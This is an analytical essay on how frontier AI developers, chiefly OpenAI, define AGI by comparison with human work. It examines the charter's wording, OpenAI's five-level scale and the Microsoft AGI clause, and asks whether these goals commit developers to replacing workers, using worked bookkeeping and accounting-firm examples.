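# How frontier AI developers define AGI by human work, and whether that commits them to replacing it

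## The stated goals and the words needed to judge them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a very wide range of tasks at or above human level. There is no agreed test for it. Developers set the range and the level differently, and several set both by comparing AI with people at work. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models are called frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind (maker of Gemini), Meta (owner of Facebook) and xAI (Elon Musk's company, maker of Grok). *AGI*, a briefing by the AI evaluation organization METR, cites statements of intent to build AGI from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

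If AGI means a machine that does people's work better than they do, a company trying to build it can look like a company trying to replace them. Whether it is one matters for politics as well as wages. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about the political effects of the technology his company is building. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, so people whose work nobody needs may lose their influence over government.

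### The goals and where they come from

The best-known statements of the goal differ considerably in authority. OpenAI's April 2018 charter sets out the principles on which the company pursues its mission, so the charter's definition of AGI is OpenAI's own. The public learned of OpenAI's five levels of progress through the press. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the company showed them to its staff on 9 July 2024 and Bloomberg reported them two days later. Axios reprinted the list in *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024).

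Leopold Aschenbrenner used the phrase "drop-in remote worker" in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his book-length manuscript *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). The phrase did not come from a company's mission statement, and he had already left OpenAI, as *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) notes. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" summarizes a longer definition in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He calls such systems "powerful AI" because he dislikes the term AGI. He presents the definition as a description of what is coming, which is weaker than a promise by Anthropic to build it.

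In 2025 some executives began to describe the goal in terms of the person it would serve. Mark Zuckerberg did so in Meta's July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "personal AGI" in a livestream that year, covered by The Decoder. Financial Express' *Sam Altman wants to 'increase efforts on developing personal AGI'* reported that he named it as his third priority in a May 2026 post on X, alongside faster research and faster companies.

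| Date | Who, and where | The goal in one line | What AI is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI, charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | People, across most paid work |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | A "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company like a new hire and works alone for weeks | One remote employee |
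| July 2024 | OpenAI, internal levels, via Axios | Five levels, from chatbots up to AI that can do the work of an organization | A whole organization |
| October 2024 | Amodei, Anthropic | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | A population of top experts |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg, Meta | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone | Nobody; it serves the user's own aims |
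| 2025 and May 2026 | Altman, OpenAI, via The Decoder and Financial Express | A "personal AGI" that helps everyone achieve their goals | Nobody; it serves the user's own aims |

A work-based definition uses paid work, workers or organizations as its standard. A cognitive definition uses mental abilities such as learning and reasoning and leaves out pay. The definition METR gives as common, AI that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, is cognitive. The two kinds overlap because most of what an office worker does is cognitive. Amodei's definition combines them. He compares the system's intelligence with a Nobel laureate's and its way of working with that of "a smart employee".

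OpenAI has three rows in the table, and they don't obviously describe the same thing. In June 2026, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, denied that automating everything was the goal, according to TechRadar. Speaking of "OpenAI's goal" without giving the wording and the year is therefore risky.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a piece of work with a recognizable result, such as a paid invoice. A job is the bundle of tasks that one employer pays one person to do. An occupation is all the jobs, across employers, that involve roughly the same tasks.

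A hypothetical bookkeeper at a building firm works 40 hours a week and has ten recurring tasks. She enters suppliers' bills, pays them, sends invoices to customers, chases the late ones, files receipts, runs the payroll, matches the ledger to the bank statement, prepares the sales-tax return and draws up the monthly accounts. Her tenth task is to go through those accounts with the owner and sort out whatever looks wrong. To keep the sums easy, each task takes four hours a week.

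Automation means a machine does a task that a person used to do. When software starts sending the invoices by itself, the firm has automated one task out of ten. Augmentation means a machine makes a person more productive, or able to do new things, while the person stays in the work. A program augments the bookkeeper when it helps her draft a cash forecast, which she never had the time or training to do before. The two overlap. Automated invoicing frees four hours of her time, and if she spends them on the accounts, automating one task has augmented her in another.

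Replacement means that somebody's whole job, and not only some of its tasks, gets done without that person or a successor. If a bookkeeper retires and the firm lets its software carry on alone, the software has replaced her, even though the firm dismissed nobody and the change won't appear in layoff statistics. No machine has replaced her if the firm hires another bookkeeper.

Now suppose that software takes over nine of the ten tasks, freeing 36 of the 40 hours and leaving only the monthly talk with the owner. Employers could respond to the same software in different ways. One owner might give the remaining four hours to the office manager and eliminate the bookkeeper's job. A larger company with ten bookkeepers might combine the four hours left in each job into one full-time job and cut the other nine. A third employer might keep the bookkeeper and fill her week with work that the firm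 never used to do.

In The Adolescence of Technology, Amodei describes a more hopeful route, using farming as his example. Even when machines do 90% of a job, he writes, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and so produce ten times the output with the same labor. Our bookkeeper could then look after ten firms, but only if ten firms want her.

More generally, if machines take over a share *a* of the hours that each unit of output needs, total hours of human work hold steady only if output grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). Output has to grow fivefold if eight tasks out of ten are automated, tenfold if nine are, and a hundredfold if 99% of the hours are. If bookkeeping takes a tenth of the labor, it will be cheaper, and some small traders who now go without it will start to buy it. But if demand only triples, there will be work for three of every ten bookkeepers. If all ten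 tasks are automated, no finite growth in output is enough to save the job in its old form. The step from nine tasks to ten is therefore much bigger than the step from eight to nine.

The arithmetic also works only if the tasks are independent, and often they aren't. The bookkeeper may notice an odd bill only because she entered the other two hundred herself. If she stops doing those nine tasks, she may get worse at the tenth.

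Amodei himself doubts that people will keep doing the last tenth for long. Developers measure where their models fail, collect tasks of that kind and train the next model on them, and he thinks most such gaps close within months. His example is image generators that used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers. This is good evidence that developers can fix defects in quality, but weaker evidence about a task like the talk with the owner, who may want a person to answer for the figures. Amodei admits he is less certain about work that benefits from a human touch.

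Farming also shows why it helps to distinguish a job from an occupation, and an occupation from employment as a whole. By Amodei's figures, 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago and a low single-digit percentage do now. The occupation shrank to a small fraction of its former share, while people who would have farmed went to work in factories and later in offices. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course, mainly because a machine with the general cognitive profile of a human would also be good at the new jobs. That is a forecast about the whole labor market, so what happens to one bookkeeper can't confirm or refute it.

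### Capability and deployment

Capability is what a system can do, and deployment is what people use it for. The goals in the table describe capabilities, and the two "personal" ones add who should have the systems. None of them is a staffing plan, and employers decide whether a system replaces a worker. A system could outperform the bookkeeper at all ten tasks, and she could still keep her job for years because the owner has never heard of it or because the tax office requires a human signature.

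OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 illustrates the gap. That day, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left it to users to decide, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Whether or not he is right, his belief has to be about capability, because customers had not yet reorganized any work around the model.

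Some definitions of AGI depend on deployment. METR lists two that use economic effects: $100 billion in profits, and growth in world output of 10%. A system that never left the laboratory could not meet either. But neither definition requires job losses, since a firm can earn more by doing more with the people it has. METR's own working definition, AI that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", is ambiguous, because "automates" can mean that the system can take over the work or that it has done so. Only the first reading fits the rest of the briefing, in which METR treats the effect on employment as uncertain and dependent on how fast firms adopt AI, how fast capabilities advance and what barriers regulators put up.

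The people who expect the most from AI also distinguish between its ability to do jobs and its displacement of workers. Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027, by which he meant systems able to automate basically all jobs that people could do remotely, but added that social choices or regulation could easily slow the rollout in medicine and law. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI might be one to two years away, but he gave a range of one to five years, counted from 2025, for the displacement of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. He attributes the longer range to slow adoption in traditional companies, which he thinks will only delay the displacement, partly because startups with few employees may take the market from companies that are slow to change.

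Replacement is harder to define when a new firm that uses software takes business from an older firm that employs a person. Suppose a new building firm has never had a bookkeeper, keeps its books with software, and wins all the customers of an older firm, whose bookkeeper then loses her job. Neither owner swapped a person for a program, but across the market, software now does the work she used to do, which is replacement in every way that matters to her. It still required a deployment decision, which the new firm made even though it never employed her.

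Developers have some influence over such decisions. Amodei says business customers face a choice between "cost savings" (the same output with fewer people) and "innovation" (more output with the same number). He expects the market to produce both and says any competitive AI company will have to serve both, but he sees some room to steer customers towards innovation. It is unclear how much room there is, and he gives no figures.

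### Three senses of commitment

The question whether these goals commit a developer to replacing people runs together three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

A goal can commit a developer logically, meaning that it would be contradictory for the developer to reach the goal without people losing their jobs. The test is whether there is a consistent case in which the developer has reached the goal and the bookkeeper still has her job. One such case, however unlikely in practice, is enough to show that the goal does not logically require job losses.

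A goal may also influence which abilities researchers train for, which tests they use to measure progress and which products the company sells. Suppose one developer counts how many of the ten bookkeeping tasks its model completes alone, and another measures how much better the bookkeeper does when she uses the model. They may well end up with different products, and the first developer's would be easier to use without her. How much a goal influences these choices is a question of cause and effect, which reading the definition more closely won't settle.

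Finally, a company can bind itself to a goal by writing it into a charter or a contract. In its charter, OpenAI uses the word "commit" for promises to use whatever influence it has over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, to avoid enabling uses that unduly concentrate power, and to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and start helping it. None of these promises obliges OpenAI either to replace workers or to keep them in work. OpenAI would even consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped somebody else build AGI. A contract is more binding than a charter, since the other party can usually enforce it. The profit figure in METR's list comes from a press report about a definition shared by Microsoft and OpenAI, and it doesn't specify who does the work either.

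An answer in one sense doesn't carry over to the others. A goal might neither imply replacement nor oblige anyone to bring it about, while the tests and sales targets based on it still encourage replacement. For example, a developer that promises every user a personal assistant may find that its best customers are employers who want a smaller payroll.

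## OpenAI's charter definition, term by term

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The definition appears in the sentence that states OpenAI's mission, and the rest of the charter doesn't explain any of the terms. The text has not changed since at least March 2019, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

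People who restate the definition often change it. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's threshold as a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. That threshold is easier to reach because the system need not be autonomous, can match humans rather than outperform them, and need not do physical work.

### "Highly autonomous systems"

"Highly" is weaker than "fully", so a system can meet the definition while somebody supervises it. The charter sets no limit on how much supervision is allowed, but a sensible limit is what a competent employee in the same job gets. The owner of the building firm tells his bookkeeper what he wants, answers her questions and goes through the accounts with her every month. Software that enters 200 bills and flags the two odd ones for him works about as independently as she does. If he has to approve every entry, at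 30 seconds each, he spends 100 minutes on a task that used to take her four hours. The firm saves time, but he is doing part of the work himself, so calling the software highly autonomous would be an exaggeration.

Some supervision, such as the signature that a tax office requires, has nothing to do with a system's ability. It makes more sense to ignore such requirements when judging whether a system is AGI, because otherwise a legislature could postpone AGI by passing a law.

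The word "autonomous" also rules out tools, because it limits the definition to work that a system can do largely by itself. A spreadsheet adds up columns better than anyone, and a good accounting program might let a bookkeeper serve twice as many firms, but both need a person to operate them. Augmenting human work, however much, therefore brings a developer no closer to AGI in the charter's sense.

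The plural "systems" leaves open whether one system has to cover most work or whether a thousand specialized ones could cover it between them, with one for invoices and another for X-rays. On the second reading, a whole industry's products could together count as AGI even if none of them were general. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft, which became public in 2026 as a trial exhibit, is stricter because it requires a single system to meet the standard. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, quote the contract's definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

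### "Outperform humans"

A worker can do better than another by making fewer mistakes, finishing sooner or costing less, and may be better on one measure but worse on another. Suppose the bookkeeper spends 16 hours a month entering bills, at $30 an hour, and makes one error. Software enters the same bills in four minutes for $20 but makes four errors. She is more accurate but slower, and which of them costs less overall depends on the price of fixing an error. At $50 an error, she costs the firm $530 and the software costs $220. At $500 an error, she costs $980 and the software costs $2,020. The two cost the same at about $153 an error.

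In ordinary English, to outperform somebody is to get better results, and being cheaper isn't enough. "Outperform" in the charter therefore most naturally refers to the quality of work, and perhaps its speed. But employers also care about cost. A system that did better work than people at ten times their wages could be AGI under the charter, yet hardly any employer would replace anyone with it.

Developers' comparisons often cover only one of these measures. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model could do a job search in 2 minutes 51 seconds that would take a person five hours, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. That is about 105 times as fast, but the comparison doesn't measure whether the model found better jobs or what the search cost.

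"Humans" is vague too. Most adults can't prepare a sales-tax return, so software could beat a typical adult at most skilled work long before it could beat the people who do that work for a living. Comparing it with those workers is more useful, since they are the people an employer would otherwise hire. The comparison also depends on what tools they have. A bookkeeper who used a spreadsheet in 2018 may have an AI assistant in 2026. If she can use the same model she is being compared with, the model alone has to beat the two of them working together, which is much harder than beating her with her 2018 tools.

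### "Most"

"Most" normally means more than half, but the charter doesn't specify half of what. The table describes an imaginary economy of 100 workers who all work the same hours. Every occupation has ten tasks, and each task takes a tenth of the time.

| Occupation | Workers | Hourly wage | Share of all wages | Tasks at which AI outperforms people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 50 | $15 | 25% | 0 of 10 |
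| Builders | 15 | $20 | 10% | 0 of 10 |
| Accountants | 20 | $40 | 27% | 9 of 10 |
| Programmers | 10 | $70 | 23% | 9 of 10 |
| Lawyers | 5 | $90 | 15% | 9 of 10 |

AI outperforms people at 27 of the 50 tasks, or 54%. Those tasks account for 58.5% of all wages but 31.5% of the hours, because the most people work in the lowest-paid jobs. There is no occupation in which AI outperforms people at every task. The system is therefore AGI if "most" means most tasks or wages, but not if it means most hours or whole occupations.

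Measuring work by wages fits the phrase "economically valuable" best, but it counts an hour of a lawyer's time as much as six hours of a care worker's. Measuring it by hours gives every worker's time equal weight and is closer to what people have in mind when they worry about jobs. A count of tasks depends on how finely the work is divided: splitting one legal task into five would raise AI's score even if the system hadn't changed. Counting whole occupations is the strictest option and comes closest to measuring whether AI could take over jobs.

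### "Economically valuable work"

If work is economically valuable only when somebody pays for it, then looking after a child counts when a nanny does it but not when a parent does. If it is valuable whenever somebody would be willing to pay for it, unpaid care counts too. Suppose the people in the imaginary economy also do unpaid care at home that adds up to half as many hours as their paid work. Counting that care at a care worker's wage reduces the share of work at which AI is ahead from 58.5% to 46.8%, so a system that was AGI by value no longer is. OpenAI probably meant only paid work, since "economically valuable" would otherwise exclude very little. That reading has the odd result that a system could be AGI without being any use for a large part of what people do all day.

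Whether the charter covers physical labor is easier to settle from its text. Plumbers and farm workers earn wages, and nothing in the charter restricts the work to what a person can do at a desk. Fortune's version adds the word "cognitive," which isn't in the charter. In the imaginary economy, that word excludes the care workers and builders, so AI is ahead in 90% of the remaining hours instead of 31.5% of all hours.

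Altman seems to use the narrower sense. In *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 龙 reported on a podcast interview Altman gave in the summer of 2026. Altman judged that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was already near the threshold, but he expected robots to need another two or three years to reach the point that chatbots reached with ChatGPT. He can hold both views if physical work doesn't count, or if he thinks desk work makes up more than half of all work by itself.

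### The moving yardstick

Settling all these terms would still leave a problem if "most" refers to the value of work at current prices. Suppose that task group A accounts for 60% of all wages and task group B for 40%, and that an AI system comes to outperform people at everything in A and nothing in B. The system is then AGI, because it outperforms people at 60% of paid work by value. But now that anyone can buy A from a machine, the price of A falls until A accounts for only 10% of the total. The system is as capable as before, but it no longer meets the charter's definition, because its own success at A has reduced A's share of the value of paid work.

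To see how far the price has to fall, suppose total pay is $100, with $60 for A and $40 for B. If spending on B stays the same, A's share reaches 10% when spending on A drops to about $4.44, a fall of 93%. If people spend all their savings from A on more of B, total pay stays at $100 and A's share reaches 10% when spending on A drops to $10, a fall of 83%.

A's share doesn't have to shrink. Spending is price times quantity, so if the price of A halves and buyers buy three times as much of it, spending on A rises from $60 to $90 and its share rises to 69%. The share falls when demand grows too little to make up for the lower price. This happened in farming because people eat only so much, however cheap food gets.

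The effect is stronger if we count only wages rather than all spending, because what a customer pays for software isn't a wage. If machines took over A completely, nobody would earn wages from it, and the system wouldn't outperform people at any of the work they still did for pay.

The definition therefore needs a fixed base year. Let *w* be the share of wages that each kind of work earned in that year, and let *x* be 1 if AI now outperforms people at that work and 0 if it doesn't. AI's score is the sum of *w* × *x* over all kinds of work. In the example, the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, whatever happens to prices afterwards. With current wage shares, it would drop to 0.1. Statisticians similarly track inflation by pricing the same basket of goods each year.

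The choice of base year affects which systems qualify as AGI. If the base year were 1776, when most Americans lived on farms, a fleet of self-driving tractors and harvesters might qualify. The obvious choice is 2018, when OpenAI wrote the charter, but that leaves out any kind of work that has appeared since. A developer could report a second score with recent wage shares to cover new work. If OpenAI had written "all" instead of "most", developers would not need a base year or wage shares, because the shares make no difference to a system that outperforms humans at everything.

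### What the charter binds OpenAI to

The mission in the charter is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Building AGI is secondary, since OpenAI promises only to attempt it and helping others succeed would also fulfill the mission. A system that met the definition but enriched only its owners would count as a failure. "All of humanity" could mean every single person, in which case OpenAI fails unless the bookkeeper also ends up better off, or it could mean humanity taken together, in which case large gains elsewhere could outweigh her loss.

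Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, has described how people could lose work and still benefit. In a talk published by OpenAI (2026), he spoke of a world in which automation provides the goods and services people depend on at little or no cost, so that everyone's basic material needs are met. He also favored new or larger social safety nets, since markets might not adapt quickly enough to such rapid change.

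The definition also affects OpenAI's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first. The charter's typical trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI might judge a rival to be two years from AGI if only desk work counts, but 20 years away if care and construction count too. OpenAI leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", so it has kept a good deal of discretion.

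It is still unclear whether anyone could enforce the charter in court. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued Altman, Brockman and the company in 2024 for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He alleged that they had abandoned the nonprofit's mission and used his donations to build a for-profit business. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the time limit for suing was three years.

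The jurors didn't get past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the decision substantive, not technical, but he described a finding about when and why Musk sued. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pointed out that there was no finding on breach of charitable trust and said Musk would appeal. The trial therefore established nothing about the charter's legal force.

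A ruling on the merits might not have done so either. The claims that went to the jury were about donations and corporate structure, although Mint's *How OpenAI’s Sam Altman is redefining AGI with 5 guiding principles* described OpenAI's interpretation of AGI as central to Musk's allegations. Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017, the year before OpenAI published the charter, so a court deciding what OpenAI owed him would probably have looked mainly at earlier promises. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his money came without conditions.

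### The Microsoft clause

The definition had legal force in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. On 22 July 2019, OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment and said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. This fitted OpenAI's mission, since an investor could profit from everything short of AGI while AGI itself remained available for humanity's benefit.

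The 36-page contract used the charter's test, but with "system" in the singular. It measured one system's capability against that of people at work. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether a system had passed, according to Fortune, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early. The test's ambiguities could therefore have cost Microsoft a great deal of money. In the imaginary economy above, OpenAI could have declared AGI based on wages, and Microsoft could have objected that the declaration was premature based on hours.

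A 2023 agreement between the companies added a financial test. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that under the agreement AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. "Only when" makes this a necessary condition, and according to The Decoder's account of the same report, the agreement also kept a comparison with people at most commercially valuable work. Some readers nevertheless thought that profit had replaced capability as the test.

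The profit condition measures how much money OpenAI's systems can make for its investors, which depends on rivals and prices as much as on ability. A system that outperformed people at nearly everything could earn little if three competitors sold equally good ones at cost, while a much narrower product with no competition could earn $100 billion. Falling prices are also a problem, as they are for a measure based on current wages, because the cheaper AI makes the work, the harder it is to earn the money. The condition is therefore a poor way to recognize AGI. It makes more sense as protection for investors, who could not lose their rights before OpenAI was able to pay them in full.

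METR shortens this test to $100 billion in profits, but the reported wording required only that the systems be able to generate those profits. OpenAI might therefore have declared AGI based on a forecast. At the time, OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In the same deal Microsoft took a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, in OpenAI's new for-profit company. Microsoft (2025) said that, until AGI, it would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and its Azure cloud service would keep exclusivity over OpenAI's API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the models). Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified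 AGI or the end of 2030, whichever came first. It would have access to the models through 2032, even if they were AGI.

The agreement added a panel to judge whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but no new way to measure it. The panel reduced the risk that OpenAI would declare AGI for commercial advantage, but the experts would still have had to decide whether "most" meant tasks or hours. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. They didn't repeat the definition in that sentence, so the public still couldn't tell exactly what the experts would have to verify.

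Two months later the companies stopped making payments depend on AGI. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead and noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. A date and a cap now limit the payments, instead of a definition of AGI. This is easier to administer, and the payments no longer give either company a financial reason to argue about what AGI means.

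### From "Our principles" to the "AGI era"

The day before that announcement, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which repeated the mission and gave no definition of AGI. Its five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The charter compares AI with workers, but Altman writes mostly about users, who should be able to "accomplish increasingly valuable tasks" with OpenAI's services. He describes the goal as putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible".

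Altman also suggests that governments may need to consider new economic models so that everyone can take part in creating value. He doesn't say that people will lose their jobs, but the suggestion would be puzzling if he expected ordinary wages to be enough. His statement omits the charter's promise to stop competing with a rival close to AGI. He expects instead that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. He doesn't withdraw the charter. He revised the list of principles and left AGI undefined, although Mint called the post a redefinition of the term.

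By then OpenAI's leaders had been playing down the term for a year. In March 2025 the company wrote that it no longer saw AGI as a single moment of transformation and that the first AGI would be "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". Only two months later the companies made a lot of money depend on the term, which The Decoder found ironic. Shortly before the Astra launch, Altman told the Sources podcast that AGI was "at best" very poorly defined, and that he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term".

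A poorly defined term can still have clear cases. Some men are plainly bald, even though nobody knows exactly how many hairs a man has to lose to be bald. So Altman could consistently call "AGI" poorly defined and also judge, as he did that summer, that it was very close. But a vague definition can't settle a claim that a system is near the threshold or just past it.

At the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". In *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, Constantin (2026) set his claim beside a definition that differs from the charter's but that she also attributed to OpenAI, systems that are generally smarter than humans. That definition is about intelligence and doesn't mention work.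 A model could meet it and still fall short of the charter's, for instance if it were brilliant at mathematics but couldn't keep a company's accounts for a year without help.

When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler, a technology columnist, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term, and thought it flippant of OpenAI to use it that way. Brockman's answer was not a formal declaration, and OpenAI does not seem to have made one since. The newest posts in its newsroom up to 26 October 2026 announced products.

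The evidence OpenAI presented at the launch addressed parts of the charter definition and was fairly informative about autonomy. The company said Astra could fill in online forms, update customer records and carry out long sequences of steps by itself, and its demonstrations included designing a circuit board and completing a tax return, as Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reported. People also pay for this kind of work. But a demonstration shows only that a system can do a task once, under conditions the company chose, not how often it fails or how it compares with a professional.

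OpenAI's headline scores were between 98% and 100% on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzles) and ExploitBench (attacks on software). Success on these tests may well predict success at paid work, but the tests cover little of it directly. Mathematicians and security researchers are a tiny part of the workforce, and solving ARC puzzles isn't a paid job. The newsletter Tech Trenches pointed out that OpenAI had left its own test of paid tasks, GDPval, out of both the announcement and the technical report on the model's safety. The newsletter rightly added that neither the omission nor a high GDPval score would settle whether the model was AGI.

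The launch results don't show whether Astra meets the "most" in the definition, because nobody can work out from them whether it outperforms people at 20% of paid work or at 60%. To find out, OpenAI would have to sample tasks from across the economy, weight them by the wages or hours of a fixed year, and compare Astra's unaided work with that of people who do those tasks for a living. If physical work counts, the sample would have to include care, cleaning and construction, which a model that works through a computer can't do without a robot. Brockman may still be right that Astra is AGI in some sense.

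## Levels of progress that end with AI doing an organization's work

The charter sets a single threshold, but OpenAI has also tried a scale with five levels. Executives and other senior leaders drew it up, and the company showed it to staff in July 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*. OpenAI considered the scale a work in progress and planned to ask employees, investors and its board for comments. The descriptions below come from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced and Axios reprinted.

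| Level | Name | OpenAI's description | What the level measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | An ability |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | An ability, compared with one educated person's |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | How long a system can work for a user |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Whether the results are new |
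| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The output of a whole firm or institution |

OpenAI told its staff that it was at level 1 and close to level 2, at which its systems would solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools. A level 3 agent could spend several days taking actions for a user. Level 4 is less clear, because OpenAI's document describes AI that can "aid in invention", while Bloomberg's article describes AI that comes up with innovations. Level 4 could therefore mean augmenting an inventor's work, for example by searching old patents for her, or automating it by coming up with the invention.

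The scale doesn't mention AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI at level 4, level 5 or some later level 6, and suspected that the company preferred to leave this open. The Decoder equated level 5 with the charter's definition of AGI, but a system could meet either standard without meeting the other. A system that could run an accounting firm and nothing else would do an organization's work without outperforming people at most paid work. A system might also beat people at most tasks one at a time but be unable to coordinate those tasks well enough to run a firm.

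There is little sign that OpenAI still uses the scale. AllMind's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is 'not a super useful term'* reports that in August 2025 Altman wanted to talk about "levels of progress" instead of AGI, but that phrase may not refer to these five levels. When OpenAI published detailed measurements of its progress in September 2026, it compared its systems with a research intern and didn't assign them a level. Willison (2026) suggested that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, had become OpenAI's "new AGI".

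### A scale that changes what it measures

Axios compared OpenAI's scale with the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Those levels all measure roughly how much of the driving the car does by itself. OpenAI's levels measure several different things, starting with a system's abilities, then how long it can work and whether it produces anything new, and finally whether it can do the work of an organization.

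As a result, a system could reach the levels out of order. A bookkeeper without a doctorate can work for days without instructions, so software with the same abilities would reach level 3 without level 2. Level 5 doesn't require level 4, because a bus company can run for decades without inventing anything. A program that discovers new mathematical proofs might be an innovator and still be very bad at keeping a firm's records for a week.

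The word "organization" also covers everything from a corner shop to a government department. A freelance translator with a registered company is arguably an organization of one person. Software that did all her work would then be at the top of the scale, although it would probably be easier to build than software that makes scientific discoveries.

### An accounting firm and a hospital

Suppose two partners run an accounting firm with no other staff and work 80 hours a week between them. They spend 70 hours preparing accounts and tax returns, answering clients and sending bills. They spend the other ten choosing clients, deciding which doubtful deductions to claim, and signing. Software that does only the routine work covers 87.5% of the hours. If a better system could also make the decisions as well as the partners do, it could do all the firm's work.

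The firm would still need an owner to receive the profits, somebody with authority to deal with the tax office for its clients, and somebody to be liable for mistakes. If an error costs a client a $20,000 penalty, he can't recover it from the software, which has no money and can't be sued. These roles don't take many hours, but they affect who can leave. One partner might retire while the other signs the returns for two hours a week, or both might stay and take on five times as many clients. Or the software's developer might sell directly to the clients. The firm would then disappear, and either the developer would accept liability for errors or the clients would bear the risk.

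A hospital's work is much harder for AI to take over. Most of the staff lift patients, draw blood, operate or clean, which an AI system can't do without robots. It could still keep the records, plan the shifts and read the scans. Authority is also more divided than in the accounting firm. The law restricts prescribing and surgery to licensed people, and patients have to consent to treatment. If two patients need the last intensive-care bed, an AI system might choose as well as an experienced doctor, but the family of the patient who doesn't get it will want a person or a board to answer for the choice. Many hospitals belong to a charity or a government, so there may be no owner who could simply decide to run the hospital without staff.

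It makes sense to ignore liability, ownership and legal authority when judging whether a system has reached level 5, just as we would ignore a required signature when judging whether a system is AGI. Level 5 then means that a system can do everything employees do in at least one kind of organization. This leaves less for employees than the charter definition, under which people may still be better at up to half of all paid work. People could still own and govern a level 5 organization, and could still choose to employ others.

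### Whether level 5 is already beyond human level

No single person can do the work of a hospital, so critics can object that level 5 describes superintelligence and doesn't belong at the end of a scale for tracking progress toward human-level AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "collective superintelligence" for a system that achieves superior performance by combining many smaller intelligences, which sounds a lot like AI running a large organization.

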